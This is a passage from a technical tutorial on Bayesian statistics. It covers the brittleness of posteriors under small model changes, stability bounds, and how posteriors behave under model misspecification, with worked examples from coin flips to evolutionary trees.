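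In the example with the wrong noise level, leaving V out of the summaries would remove the network's error. The working posterior would then be the exact posterior for this simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would still be too narrow, because the mean of 100 readings from the real instrument has a standard error of 0.2. Leaving V out would also discard the only summary that shows the noise level is wrong.

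## Why closeness in the wrong sense guarantees nothing

A neural network can have a tiny average error over simulated data and still give a badly wrong posterior for one data set. Total variation distance between two models has the same weakness, because it too averages over all the data the models could produce. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* that, for most models of continuous data, a change to the model that is arbitrarily small in total variation can produce almost any posterior conclusion.

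### Why coins are safe

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a shorter paper by the same three mathematicians, starts with a case where rough inputs do no harm. A bag holds 102 coins. One always lands heads and the other 101 are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it 10 times and gets 10 heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is

$$\frac{1}{1+101\times 2^{-10}}\approx 0.91$$

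Now suppose the other coins really land heads only 49% of the time, so the correct answer is 0.93, and the person also miscounts the coins as 100. Replacing 101 by 99 in the formula still gives 0.91. Even a very wrong count stops mattering after enough heads. Someone who believes the bag holds a million coins gets 0.001 after 10 heads but 0.999 after 30.

A fair coin gives each of its two outcomes a probability of one half, so an absolute error of 0.01 is a relative error of only 2%. But each possible value of a reading with many decimal places has a tiny probability, and a much smaller absolute error can reduce that probability to zero.

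### The brittleness theorem

Let μ(θ) be the distribution of one reading when the parameter is θ. A second model is within α of the first if, for each θ, its distribution is less than α from μ(θ) in total variation. The theorem also holds for the Prokhorov distance, which is never larger than total variation because it treats moving probability a short way as a small change. Let Φ be the quantity of interest, such as the mean of a reading or the chance that it exceeds a safety limit. The data are n independent readings, each known only to lie within δ of a recorded value x. Write B_δ(x) for that interval. The main condition is

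$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\;\sup_{x}\;\sup_{\theta}\;\mu(\theta)[B_\delta(x)]=0$$

In words, a short enough interval has a small probability wherever it lies and whatever θ is. Normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation meet this condition. Coin flips do not, and neither do normal distributions whose standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The theorem states that for every α > 0 there is a precision δ(α) such that, for all finer precisions, any number of readings and any recorded values,

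$$\inf E[\Phi\mid\text{data}]\;\le\;\Phi_{\min}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup E[\Phi\mid\text{data}]\;\ge\;\Phi_{\max}$$

The infimum and supremum run over all models within α of the original. Φ_min and Φ_max are the lowest and highest values of Φ that the prior allowed, ignoring any with zero prior probability. Across these models, the posterior estimates therefore span the whole range from Φ_min to Φ_max.

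The proof makes the data impossible under most values of θ. To push the estimate towards Φ_max, it takes every θ with a lower value of Φ, removes the probability in the interval around one of the readings, and moves it elsewhere. Those values of θ now have a likelihood of zero, so the posterior falls entirely on the rest. The change is smaller than α if the interval's probability was smaller than α. Making one reading impossible makes the whole data set impossible, so δ(α) does not depend on n. For normal readings with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.001, any interval narrower than 0.0025 will do, so recording the readings to three decimal places is enough.

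### A gap around the observed point

The paper illustrates this with two models of a single reading x between 0 and 1. Model a has the density

$$f^a(x,\theta)=(1-\theta)\left(1+\tfrac1\theta\right)(1-x)^{1/\theta}+\theta\left(1+\tfrac1{1-\theta}\right)x^{1/(1-\theta)}$$

Most of the probability is near x = 0 when θ is near 0, and near x = 1 when θ is near 1. The prior for θ is uniform, the reading is 1/2, and the aim is to estimate the mean of the distribution that produced the reading. By symmetry, the estimate under model a is 1/2.

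Model b is the same except in a narrow gap around 1/2. There, for every θ below 0.999, it multiplies the density by one billionth, then rescales the whole density slightly so that it still integrates to 1. The evidence under model b has two parts:

$$\int_0^{0.999}10^{-9}f^a\!\left(\tfrac12,\theta\right)d\theta\approx 4.2\times10^{-10},\qquad \int_{0.999}^{1}f^a\!\left(\tfrac12,\theta\right)d\theta\approx 5.0\times10^{-7}$$

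The second integral is small because f^a(½, θ) is close to 1 − θ when θ is near 1, so its value is about 0.001²/2. Under model a, these values of θ have a posterior probability of about one in a million. But under model b, the gap makes the other part of the evidence even smaller, so the odds in favour of these values are about 1,200 to 1. The estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.998. A mirror-image gap that affects every θ except those below 0.001 would move it to 0.002.

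Narrowing the gap brings the two models closer without changing the estimate, as long as the reading is precise enough to lie inside the gap.

| Width of the gap | Largest total variation distance at any θ | Largest KL divergence of a from b at any θ | Chance under model a that the reading falls in the gap | Estimate after a reading of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.15 | 0.4% | 0.998 |
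| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.015 | 0.04% | 0.998 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000075 | 0.00015 | 0.0004% | 0.998 |

A small KL divergence between the models does not protect this estimate either, because the divergence is also an average over possible readings. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Comments on "When Bayesian Inference Shatters"?* guessed that one could make the notch low enough to force the conclusion, then narrow enough to make the divergence as small as desired. The relative error inside the notch is a factor of a billion at every width. Another commenter proposed measuring closeness by the largest log-ratio between two priors' probabilities for any hypothesis. That kind of measure, applied to likelihoods, puts models a and b far apart.

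### Priors that fix only some features

An analyst could try to exclude such models by specifying more about the unknown distribution, such as its moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on). Suppose we know only that X lies between 0 and 1, and we want its mean. A full prior over every possible distribution would require specifying infinitely many moments. Owhadi and colleagues consider the more realistic case where the analyst states a joint prior for only the first k moments.

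Their second theorem shows that this is never enough if the readings are precise enough. For any k, any n and any joint prior with a density, one full prior that agrees with the joint prior gives a posterior mean close to 0, and another gives one close to 1. Bayesian inference can therefore be brittle when only finitely many features of the distribution are known, although it is robust when finitely many are unknown.

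The reason is easiest to see when the mean is the only specified moment. A distribution with mean 0.3 might put 70% of its probability at 0 and 30% at 1, which rules out every reading in between. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory report *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, Wallstrom and Higdon (2013) give a more extreme example. For every mean up to 0.99, their model puts all the probability on a single point, so two different readings are impossible. For higher means, it spreads a tiny share of the probability over the observed values. A million readings could then all be below 0.1 while the posterior mean is above 0.99.

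How precise do the readings have to be? For one reading known to within δ, and a uniform prior over the possible values of the first k moments, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* gives a lower limit on the largest possible posterior mean:

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}$$

The prior mean is 1/2. For the formula to guarantee a worst case of at least 0.9, δ must be about one millionth when k is 1 and about 10⁻²³ when k is 5. No instrument is that precise. The formula is conservative, since the two-point distributions cause brittleness with much coarser readings when k is 1. Still, the paper suggests that at a fixed precision, this kind of brittleness disappears once the prior fixes enough moments.

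### Learning and robustness

The worst models in these theorems give the observed data almost no probability for most values of θ. One possible remedy is to forbid that. Suppose we want the probability that a reading exceeds 3/4, and we know only that the mean of the unknown distribution is 3/8 on average over the prior. Before any data, the largest possible estimate is 1/2. After precise readings, it is 1. Now require every candidate distribution to give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The largest possible estimate becomes

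$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^2}$$

When α is 1, every candidate fits the data equally well, so the largest estimate stays at 1/2, but nobody can learn anything from the data. The largest estimate is 0.8 when α is 2 and 0.99 when α is 10, whatever the number of readings. This is because the likelihood ratio between two candidates can be as large as α², which can turn even odds into 4 to 1 and 100 to 1, respectively.

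If the limit applies to each reading separately, with a factor γ, then α² becomes γ²ⁿ after n readings. With an allowance of 1% per reading, the largest estimate is 0.88 after 100 readings and over 0.99999999 after 1,000. The same build-up of systematic errors makes a slightly wrong likelihood dangerous in a large sample.

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic, which is true in their set-up, where each candidate's likelihood can be anything within the permitted range. But learning only requires the likelihood to differ between hypotheses, and it can do so even when we know it accurately for each one, as robustness requires. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the likelihood is more than 10³⁵ times higher for a 70% chance of heads than for a fair coin. If the working likelihood is within 1% of the exact one everywhere, we learn a great deal from the data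 and the posterior odds are off by at most about 2%.

### Is it cheating to build the model after seeing the data?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the theorems but deny that they threaten Bayesian inference, because the bad models depend on the data. In their main example, the four readings are 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, and the model is a family of beta distributions with mean θ. The true θ is 0.30, and the posterior mean is 0.26. Cutting small notches in the densities at the four readings, for every θ below 0.99, pushes the posterior mean above 0.99. If θ is 0.99, the chance of four readings of 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸. The notches could only be placed after seeing the readings, and nobody would believe in them at that point.

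A commenter on LessWrong said the construction was cheating and offered a parody. Someone prays for a miracle, generates a million random digits, then writes down a prior under which exactly those digits are strong evidence for God. This prior is very close in total variation to one under which no string of digits would be evidence for or against God.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that Bayesian sensitivity analysis always uses the worst prior given the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They add that it is circular to object only to priors that depend on the data "too much" if the degree of brittleness decides what counts as too much. This is a fair defence of the method but not of the class of models. When any distribution may replace a tenth of the prior, the worst case also depends on the data, yet some conclusions still hold, such as that a coin with 700 heads in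 1,000 flips favours heads. A small distance in total variation allows so many models that no conclusion holds for all of them. Wallstrom and Higdon similarly conclude that the class is too large and contains models already adapted to every data set that could occur.

Another objection is that the bad models look unnatural. The three mathematicians compare them to unstable schemes for solving equations of fluid flow on a grid, where the solution can blow up if the time step is too long for the grid spacing. A scheme that breaks this rule may look absurd, but people still need to know the rule. They ask whether Bayesian inference lacks a similar stability condition, and say that the bad priors are directions of instability, which multiply as data accumulate, rather than "isolated pathologies". In the blog post *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi and Scovel add that two models a billionth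 apart in total variation are nearly impossible to tell apart by testing. Someone who trusts a model only because it passed such tests therefore has no evidence against a narrow gap.

Ruling out a gap therefore requires assumptions about the world. Commenting on an online update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, the statistician Christian Hennig suggested requiring smooth or single-peaked densities, which would exclude sudden drops around the data. A simple version limits how fast the log-ratio of two models can change with the reading. A drop to one billionth lowers the natural logarithm by 20.7. A limit of 10 per unit would exclude this drop, because it would need more than two units on each side and the whole range of the reading is only one unit long.

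### Gaps fixed in advance

Suppose someone had chosen the 0.001-wide gap in the example before taking the reading. Under model a, the reading would fall in the gap about once in 2,400 attempts. Almost all other readings would give nearly the same posterior under both models, so the average total variation distance between the posteriors is about 0.0004. This is within the average-over-data bound, which is 0.0008 here.

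With more readings, one is likely to fall in the gap, and the effect then depends on how low the density there is. If the true θ is 0.5, about 7 or 8 of 10,000 readings fall in the gap. Each shifts the log-odds by 20.7 towards the values of θ above 0.999, for a total of about 155. But an average reading favours 0.5 over 0.999 by about 7, so the 10,000 readings together favour it by about 70,000, and the gap does no noticeable harm. If the density in the gap were exactly zero, a single reading there would permanently rule out every θ below 0.999. The two gaps are almost the same in total variation, but the KL divergence is 0.015 for the gap with positive density and infinite for the gap with zero density.

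### How brittleness and stability can both be true

Bounds on the effect of a likelihood error seem to contradict brittleness, since they guarantee that a small enough error has a small effect. Björn Sprungk explains in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* that the two results measure the error differently. Write L(θ,y) for the likelihood as a function of both the parameter and the data. The brittleness theorem adds up the error over all possible data y, then takes the worst θ. To restore stability, Sprungk averages over θ and takes the worst y:

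$$d=\sup_\theta\int|L(\theta,y)-\tilde L(\theta,y)|\,dy,\qquad \hat d=\sup_y\int\pi(\theta)\,|L(\theta,y)-\tilde L(\theta,y)|\,d\theta$$

A narrow gap makes d small because it affects few values of y. It leaves the second distance large, because at the values of y inside it nearly every θ has the wrong likelihood. For a precise reading, Sprungk's argument gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\frac{\hat d}{Z}$$

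where Z is the evidence density at the observed reading. For models a and b, both the second distance and Z are about 0.42 at any gap width, so the bound is about 1 and guarantees nothing. If the second distance were 0.01, the posterior after a reading of 1/2 could move by at most 0.024.

Nobody can check a likelihood at every possible y, but someone who has observed the data only needs it to be accurate at those data. The theorem on moments does not contradict the stability bounds for priors either, because two priors can agree on their first k moments and still be far apart in total variation.

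Recording data more coarsely also helps, because a small absolute error is then a small relative error. If we record only which tenth of the range a reading falls in, each central tenth has a probability of about 0.075 when θ is 0.5. An error of 0.001 in total variation can change that probability by at most a little more than 1%. In the discussion of the update, Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a coarse enough grid gives robustness but loses some ability to converge on the exact truth. They recommended coarse models over very detailed ones when information is limited. Coarsened posteriors, one of the proposed changes to Bayes' rule, use a related idea.

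### Letting the data vary

Owhadi and Scovel had hoped that judging robustness before seeing the data might remove the problem. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* tests this. It treats the data as random draws from a fixed distribution, so the posterior is random too. Inference is qualitatively robust at a prior if every sufficiently similar prior gives, with high probability, a similar posterior once the sample size n is large.

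This also fails when total variation measures the similarity of the priors, even if the model is correct. For the posterior to converge on the true value θ*, the prior must give some probability, however small, to every KL-divergence neighbourhood of θ*. An equally small change to the prior, such as cutting a tiny gap around θ*, can remove that probability, so the condition that lets data overwhelm the prior is fragile. Hennig's smoothness condition on the data's density would not help, because no sudden drop in the likelihood is involved.

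Hennig replied that this was unremarkable, because nobody would choose a prior that excludes a serious candidate for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel partly agreed. If the parameter space is bounded and the model is correct, a prior that covers every neighbourhood is robust to small enough changes.

The permitted change can be extremely small, though. Suppose there are ten parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the space is divided into boxes with sides of 0.2. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, boxes. At least one of them has a prior probability of at most about one in 10 million, so an error of that size can reduce its probability to zero. If the truth lies at the centre of that box, the posterior will always give no probability to values within 0.1 of the truth in every parameter at once. Spreading the prior evenly gives the most protection. If the parameters have no upper limit, some regions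 must have almost no prior probability, and no prior is robust in this sense.

A wrong model causes a further instability. Suppose a model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 1 when it is really 2. Moving a millionth of the prior probability to a model with the right value hardly changes the prior in total variation. But each reading adds 0.81 on average to the log odds of the new model, so the two models are typically equally probable after about 17 readings. After 100, the new model has almost all the probability, which in this case is an improvement.

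### Using an approximate posterior as the next prior

Hennig's reply works for priors that people choose, but less well for priors that a computer produces. Many systems use each posterior as the prior for the next batch of data. Owhadi and Scovel give climate prediction as an example. Exact posteriors are rarely available, so people often approximate them with many random samples, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Mathematicians usually prove that such methods converge in total variation, but this kind of convergence does not guarantee that the next posterior will be accurate.

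For example, suppose that after the first batch of data, the probability that a machine has a certain fault is 1 in 10,000. If we represent this posterior with 1,000 independent samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the fault. Removing the fault from the posterior changes it by only 0.0001 in total variation. Suppose a second batch then arrives that is a million times more likely if the machine has the fault. The ideal posterior probability of the fault is now 99%, but the probability computed from samples that missed the fault is still zero.

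With the likelihood scaled to peak at 1, each update can multiply a total variation error by up to 1/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. If Z is 0.25 every time, the worst-case bound on an initial error of 0.0001 passes 1 after seven updates, even if no further errors occur. By contrast, exact updates leave relative errors unchanged, so only new approximations add to them. If each approximation changes the log posterior density by at most 0.001 everywhere, the working posterior is still within 0.05 of the ideal one in total variation after 100 rounds. If both the exact and the working calculation also flatten the distribution before each update by raising its density to the power 0.95, the errors level off and the distance stays below about 0.01 however many rounds there are.

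Controlling the KL divergence also helps, because it is infinite if the working distribution gives zero probability to a region that the ideal one allows. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* shows that posteriors are robust to small KL errors in the prior. But controlling those errors generally means tracking the whole density instead of a set of samples, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Owhadi and colleagues point out that when the unknown is a function, such as a temperature field, most pairs of distributions have infinite KL divergence, so the condition may be impossible to meet. When the earlier data are still available, it is safer to return to the original prior and recompute the posterior from all the data, so that earlier approximations do not carry over.

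## Where the posterior goes when no setting of the model is true

Recomputing a posterior from all the data does not remove errors in the model. Even if no parameter value gives the true data distribution, the posterior narrows as data accumulate. It usually settles on the KL-closest parameter, the value whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. This may not be the value a scientist wants, and the width of the posterior generally misstates how far the estimate is likely to be from the KL-closest parameter.

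### Why the posterior settles on the KL-closest parameter

Suppose n observations are independent draws from a distribution with density g, and the model gives each observation the density p(y;θ). For two parameter values θ and θ′, the log posterior odds divided by n are

$$\frac1n\log\frac{\pi(\theta\mid y)}{\pi(\theta'\mid y)}=\frac1n\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta')}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i;\theta)}{p(y_i;\theta')}$$

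The prior's term vanishes as n grows. The sum divided by n is an average over the observations, so it approaches its expected value under g, which is a difference between two KL divergences:

$$E_g\!\left[\log\frac{p(y;\theta)}{p(y;\theta')}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta'})-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta})$$

If θ's divergence is 0.02 smaller than the other setting's, the log-odds in favour of θ grow by 0.02 per observation on average. After 1,000 observations the log-odds are about 20, which means odds of about 485 million to 1. Random variation in the log-odds grows only like √n, so it cannot reverse the result in the long run.

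The average rate at which the posterior comes to favor one parameter value over another depends only on the difference between their divergences. A value with a divergence of 5.00 comes to be favored over one with 5.02 at the same rate as a value with a divergence of 0 over one with 0.02. The posterior can therefore be extremely narrow even though every value in the model fits badly.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the true distribution and the values the prior allows. When the model is wrong, the carrier may contain several values that are equally close to the truth, unlike when the model is correct. Berk gave an example in which the division of posterior probability among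 these values never settles.

The argument from odds compares two values at a time, but a posterior may cover infinitely many, so a proof must also show that many worse values cannot together outweigh the best one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the posterior can fail to concentrate near the best value even when the prior gives some probability to every KL neighbourhood of it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, study when the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest points in models with infinitely many parameters.

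### The right centre and the wrong width

For models with a fixed number of parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe the shape of the posterior in large samples. Let θ* be the KL-closest parameter and θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value with the highest likelihood. If the log-likelihood is smooth enough near θ* and the prior density is positive there, and if the posterior narrows at the usual speed, its total variation distance from a normal distribution goes to zero. With one parameter, that normal distribution has

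$$\text{centre }\hat\theta,\qquad \text{variance }\frac{1}{nV}$$

where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves a similar result without the technical smoothness conditions, for priors and likelihoods whose logarithms are concave in θ.

The centre is right, in the sense that θ̂ converges on θ*. To judge the width, we need to know how much θ̂ varies from one data set to another. The total slope of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂. At θ* the total slope is random, with mean zero and variance nJ, where J is the variance of the slope for one observation. Since the slope changes by about nV per unit of θ, the distance from θ* to θ̂ is about the total slope divided by nV. Its variance is therefore

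$$\frac{nJ}{(nV)^2}=\frac{J}{nV^2}$$

With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the variance becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, J equals V, so it reduces to the posterior's own variance and a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. J and V generally differ when the model is wrong.

Suppose we estimate a mean with a normal model that assumes a variance of 1, but the readings' actual variance is 4. The slope for one reading is y − θ, so J is 4, while V is 1. The posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the sample mean varies with a standard deviation of 2/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample mean, which is 0.98 of the sample mean's actual standard deviation, so it contains the true mean about 67% of the time. Coverage stays at about 67% however many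 readings we take, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

The same interval can also be too wide. If the true variance is ¼, it contains the mean 99.99% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this normal model to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the true variance. The table gives large-sample results for this model and some others.

| Model | Data | Quantity estimated | Posterior variance × n | Actual variance of the estimate × n | Coverage of a 95% interval |
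|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance fixed at 1 | Variance 4 | Mean | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| Normal, variance fixed at 1 | Variance ¼ | Mean | 1 | 0.25 | 99.99% |
| Poisson | Counts with mean 4 and variance 12 | Mean | 4 | 12 | 74% |
| Laplace, scale fixed at 1 | Normal, variance 1 | Median | 1.25 | 1.57 | 92% |
| Normal, mean and variance unknown | Exponential, mean 1 | Mean | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Normal, mean and variance unknown | Exponential, mean 1 | Variance | 2 | 8 | 67% |

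The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts, such as daily hospital admissions. It forces the variance to equal the mean, but real counts often vary more, which makes the model's intervals for the mean too narrow. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially. The location that minimizes its KL divergence from the data's distribution is the median of the data.

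The last two rows come from a single posterior, which is reliable for the mean but not for the variance. Estimating the variance from the data makes the interval for the mean correct, even though exponential data are far from normal. But the uncertainty about the variance depends on how often extreme values occur, which the normal model still fixes, so the interval for the variance is half as wide as it should be.

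In more complicated models, it can be hard to predict whether intervals will be too narrow or too wide. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that either can happen when a hierarchical model, in which each group of observations has its own parameter, is wrong, depending on the true distribution. Several methods correct the width. Using the sandwich covariance instead of the posterior covariance generally reduces expected losses in large samples, according to *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*. But a corrected interval still describes uncertainty about θ*, which may not be the quantity of interest.

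### When the KL-closest parameter is the one we want

For a normal model with a fixed variance of 1, the KL divergence is a constant plus half the squared distance between θ and the true mean. The KL-closest parameter is therefore the true mean, whatever the shape of the data, provided the data have a finite variance. Similarly, the KL-closest Poisson model for a set of counts has the true mean. A company can use a normal model to estimate its average cost per claim even if individual claims are very skewed.

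But the mean is not always what we want. Suppose 95% of an instrument's readings scatter around the correct value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% come from a fault that always gives 20. The mean of all readings is 1. After 1,000 readings, the normal model with variance 1 gives a posterior centred near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which puts the correct value about 30 standard deviations away.

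This happens because minimising the KL divergence is the same as maximising the average log-density of the data. With θ at 0, the log-density of a reading of 20 is 200 below its peak. Moving θ to 1 reduces this gap to 180.5. That raises the log-density of each faulty reading by 19.5 and lowers that of each good one by only 0.5 on average, so the average over all the readings rises by 0.5. As Jewson points out, the log-density falls without limit as the density approaches zero, so a few outliers or a small change to the model's tails can move the KL-closest parameter a long way.

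Fitting the normal model's variance as well would not change its mean of 1, but if we use a Cauchy model with a scale of 1, which has heavier tails, the KL-closest centre is 0.008. This is because the Cauchy log-density at 20 is only about 6 below the peak when the centre is 0, and it hardly changes if the centre moves. Neither model is true, but the Cauchy model is much better for estimating the correct reading, while the normal model is better for estimating the average of all readings, including the faulty ones.

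The KL-closest parameter can also depend on which x values are sampled. Suppose y equals x² plus noise, and two laboratories both fit straight lines. The first samples x evenly between 0 and 1 and gets a slope of 1. The second samples x evenly between 1 and 2 and gets a slope of 3. With enough data, each laboratory has a very narrow posterior, and the two posteriors do not overlap. Each slope gives the average rate of change over its own range, but neither describes the curve elsewhere. At x = 3, the first laboratory's line predicts about 2.8 instead of 9.

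Rare events are particularly risky to predict from a wrong model. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* points out that a normal model finds the right mean and standard deviation for any data with a finite variance, but uses the normal curve for everything else. The model gives a probability of about 2 in a billion to a reading at least six standard deviations from the mean. The true probability could be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. A distribution reaches that limit if it puts 1/72 of its probability six standard deviations above the mean, 1/72 six below, and the rest at the mean.

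The three mathematicians who give this example admit that it is almost absurdly extreme, since a modest sample would show that the data were not normal. They are more concerned about distributions that look normal in the middle but have fatter tails. Suppose 99.9% of readings come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5. Readings at least six standard deviations from the mean are then about 110,000 times more common than the fitted normal distribution implies. Yet a sample of 1,000 contains on average only one reading from the wider distribution, and such a reading has a 45% chance of lying within three units of the mean, where it looks ordinary.

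### Choosing between wrong models

The posterior behaves differently when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, with equal prior probabilities. If x of n flips are heads, the posterior odds in favour of 3/4 are

$$\left(\frac{3/4}{1/4}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1/4}{3/4}\right)^{n-x}=3^{\,2x-n}$$

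Each head triples the odds and each tail divides them by three. After 53 heads in 100 flips, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are 3⁶, or 729 to 1. One hypothesis has more than 99% of the posterior whenever the number of heads differs from 50 by at least 3, which happens in about 62% of runs. The figure rises to 87% after 1,000 flips, 96% after 10,000 and 99.6% after a million, because the gap between heads and tails typically grows like √n, while a gap of 6 is always enough.

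When two false hypotheses fit the data equally well on average, chance determines which one the posterior favours, and the favoured hypothesis can change within a single run. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes readings of which half come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from one with mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. One hypothesis is that all the readings come from the first distribution, and the other is that they all come from the second. With equal prior probabilities, the prediction for the first reading is exactly right. But the posterior estimate of the mean then swings between values near −1 and +1, and spends less and less of its time near the correct mean of zero.

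When two hypotheses are both wrong but one is slightly closer to the truth, the better one's posterior probability eventually approaches 1, but the worse one can have a high posterior probability first. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) flip a fair coin and compare two hypotheses about the chance of heads: 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth, and 0.6. After 1,000 flips, the log-odds in favour of 0.42 average 7.4, but their standard deviation is 11.5, and in 14.8% of runs the worse hypothesis has more than 99% of the posterior probability. This happens in more than 1% of runs for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 flips.

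Yang and Zhu show that such extreme results also occur when each hypothesis has free parameters, as long as the two give different predictions at their best-fitting values. If those predictions are the same, the posterior probabilities don't all go to 0 or 1, but they still vary from one data set to another. Suppose a balance has no bias, and we ask whether its bias is negative or positive. Zero bias is the best fit in both cases. If the noise level is right, the posterior probability of a negative bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many weighings we make, so it lies outside the range from 1% to 99% in 2% of data sets. If we assume a noise standard deviation of only a third of the true value, it lies outside that range in 44% of data sets.

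They are mainly interested in evolutionary trees. Biologists compare the DNA of several species and calculate the posterior probability of each possible tree of descent. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave a reasonable tree a probability of 99.99% from only 739 DNA sites. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that researchers often report only those below 100%. Some of these 100% probabilities must be wrong, because different models of evolution can give conflicting trees from the same data.

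Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four equally related species, so the three possible trees that group them into two pairs were equally wrong. Different sites evolved at different rates, but the analysis assumed a single rate. In 97% of the simulations with the largest data sets, one of the three trees still had a posterior probability above 99%.

They then simulated data from a tree that did have two pairs, separated by a very short branch. With enough data, the posterior should favor the true tree, because it is closer than the other two to the process that generated the data.

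| Sites in the DNA | True tree has a probability below 1% | A wrong tree has a probability above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% of data sets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% of data sets | 16.6% of data sets |

Increasing the data tenfold made serious errors several times as common. A biologist who got the same answer with both amounts of data, and a higher probability with the larger amount, might wrongly take this as confirmation.

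The extreme probabilities might also arise because neighbouring sites in DNA are not independent, so the analysis overstates the amount of data. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause, because dependence should make the problem worse in genes, where sites interact, than in non-coding DNA, and they report the opposite. Dependence may still add to the overconfidence.

It is debatable whether the posterior is at fault. If the chance of heads really had to be 1/4 or 3/4, then 53 heads in 100 flips would be strong evidence for 3/4, because that result is very unlikely under both hypotheses but far less likely under 1/4. Yang and Zhu acknowledge the view that the error lies with the user who left out the true model. They reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference, and that decades of work on evolutionary models have not produced a true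 one. A posterior probability of 99.9% for one model over another is not evidence that the model is right, or even that it is clearly the less wrong of the two.

### A guarantee that needs no true model

Predictions from a posterior have a guarantee that holds even if every model is wrong. Suppose we predict each observation before seeing it, by averaging the models' predictions with their current posterior probabilities as weights. We then score each prediction by its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Multiplying the successive predicted probabilities gives the evidence Z for the whole data set, so the total log-loss is −log Z. If model k has prior probability w_k and likelihood L_k, then

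$$Z=\sum_j w_jL_j\;\ge\;w_kL_k\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log Z\;\le\;-\log L_k+\log\frac{1}{w_k}$$

The total log-loss of the average is at most log(1/w_k) more than that of model k, where w_k is model k's prior probability. The proof does not require the observations to be independent, or even random. With 1,000 models and equal prior probabilities, the excess over the best model is at most 6.9 in total, or 0.0007 per observation after 10,000 observations.

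When θ is continuous, no single value has positive prior probability, so the bound does not apply directly, but the extra loss is still small. For a coin with a uniform prior and 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the total log-loss is only 3.3 more than that of the best fixed chance of heads, chosen after seeing the flips. In a smooth model, this extra loss grows as about half the logarithm of n for each parameter.

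The guarantee compares the average only with the models in it. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 1/4 and 3/4, the total log-losses after 53 heads in 100 flips are:

- 80.4 for the hypothesis of 3/4
- 81.1 for the Bayesian average of the two hypotheses
- 69.3 for giving heads a probability of 1/2 every time

The average does almost as well as the better hypothesis, as guaranteed. But ignoring the data and keeping both hypotheses at equal weight would have given a prediction of 1/2 every time, which does much better than either hypothesis. If all the models are bad, the guarantee only ensures that the average's predictions are not much worse than those of the best model.

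The guarantee also covers only log-loss. Someone who cares about squared error, or about the value of a parameter, can do much worse than the best model. Several bad models can keep their posterior probability because they predict well when their predictions are averaged. This happens in a regression example by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, where the posterior fails to settle on the best model. It is one reason the posterior needs conditions to concentrate on the KL-closest parameter that the log-loss guarantee does not need.

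### When the observations depend on one another

The argument for the KL-closest parameter assumed independent observations. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends it to sequences in which each observation may depend on all the earlier ones, such as weather records. The KL divergence of a single observation is no longer enough, so he uses the divergence of the whole sequence per observation, in the limit of a long sequence:

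$$h(\theta)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,E\!\left[\log\frac{g(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_t;\theta)}\right]$$

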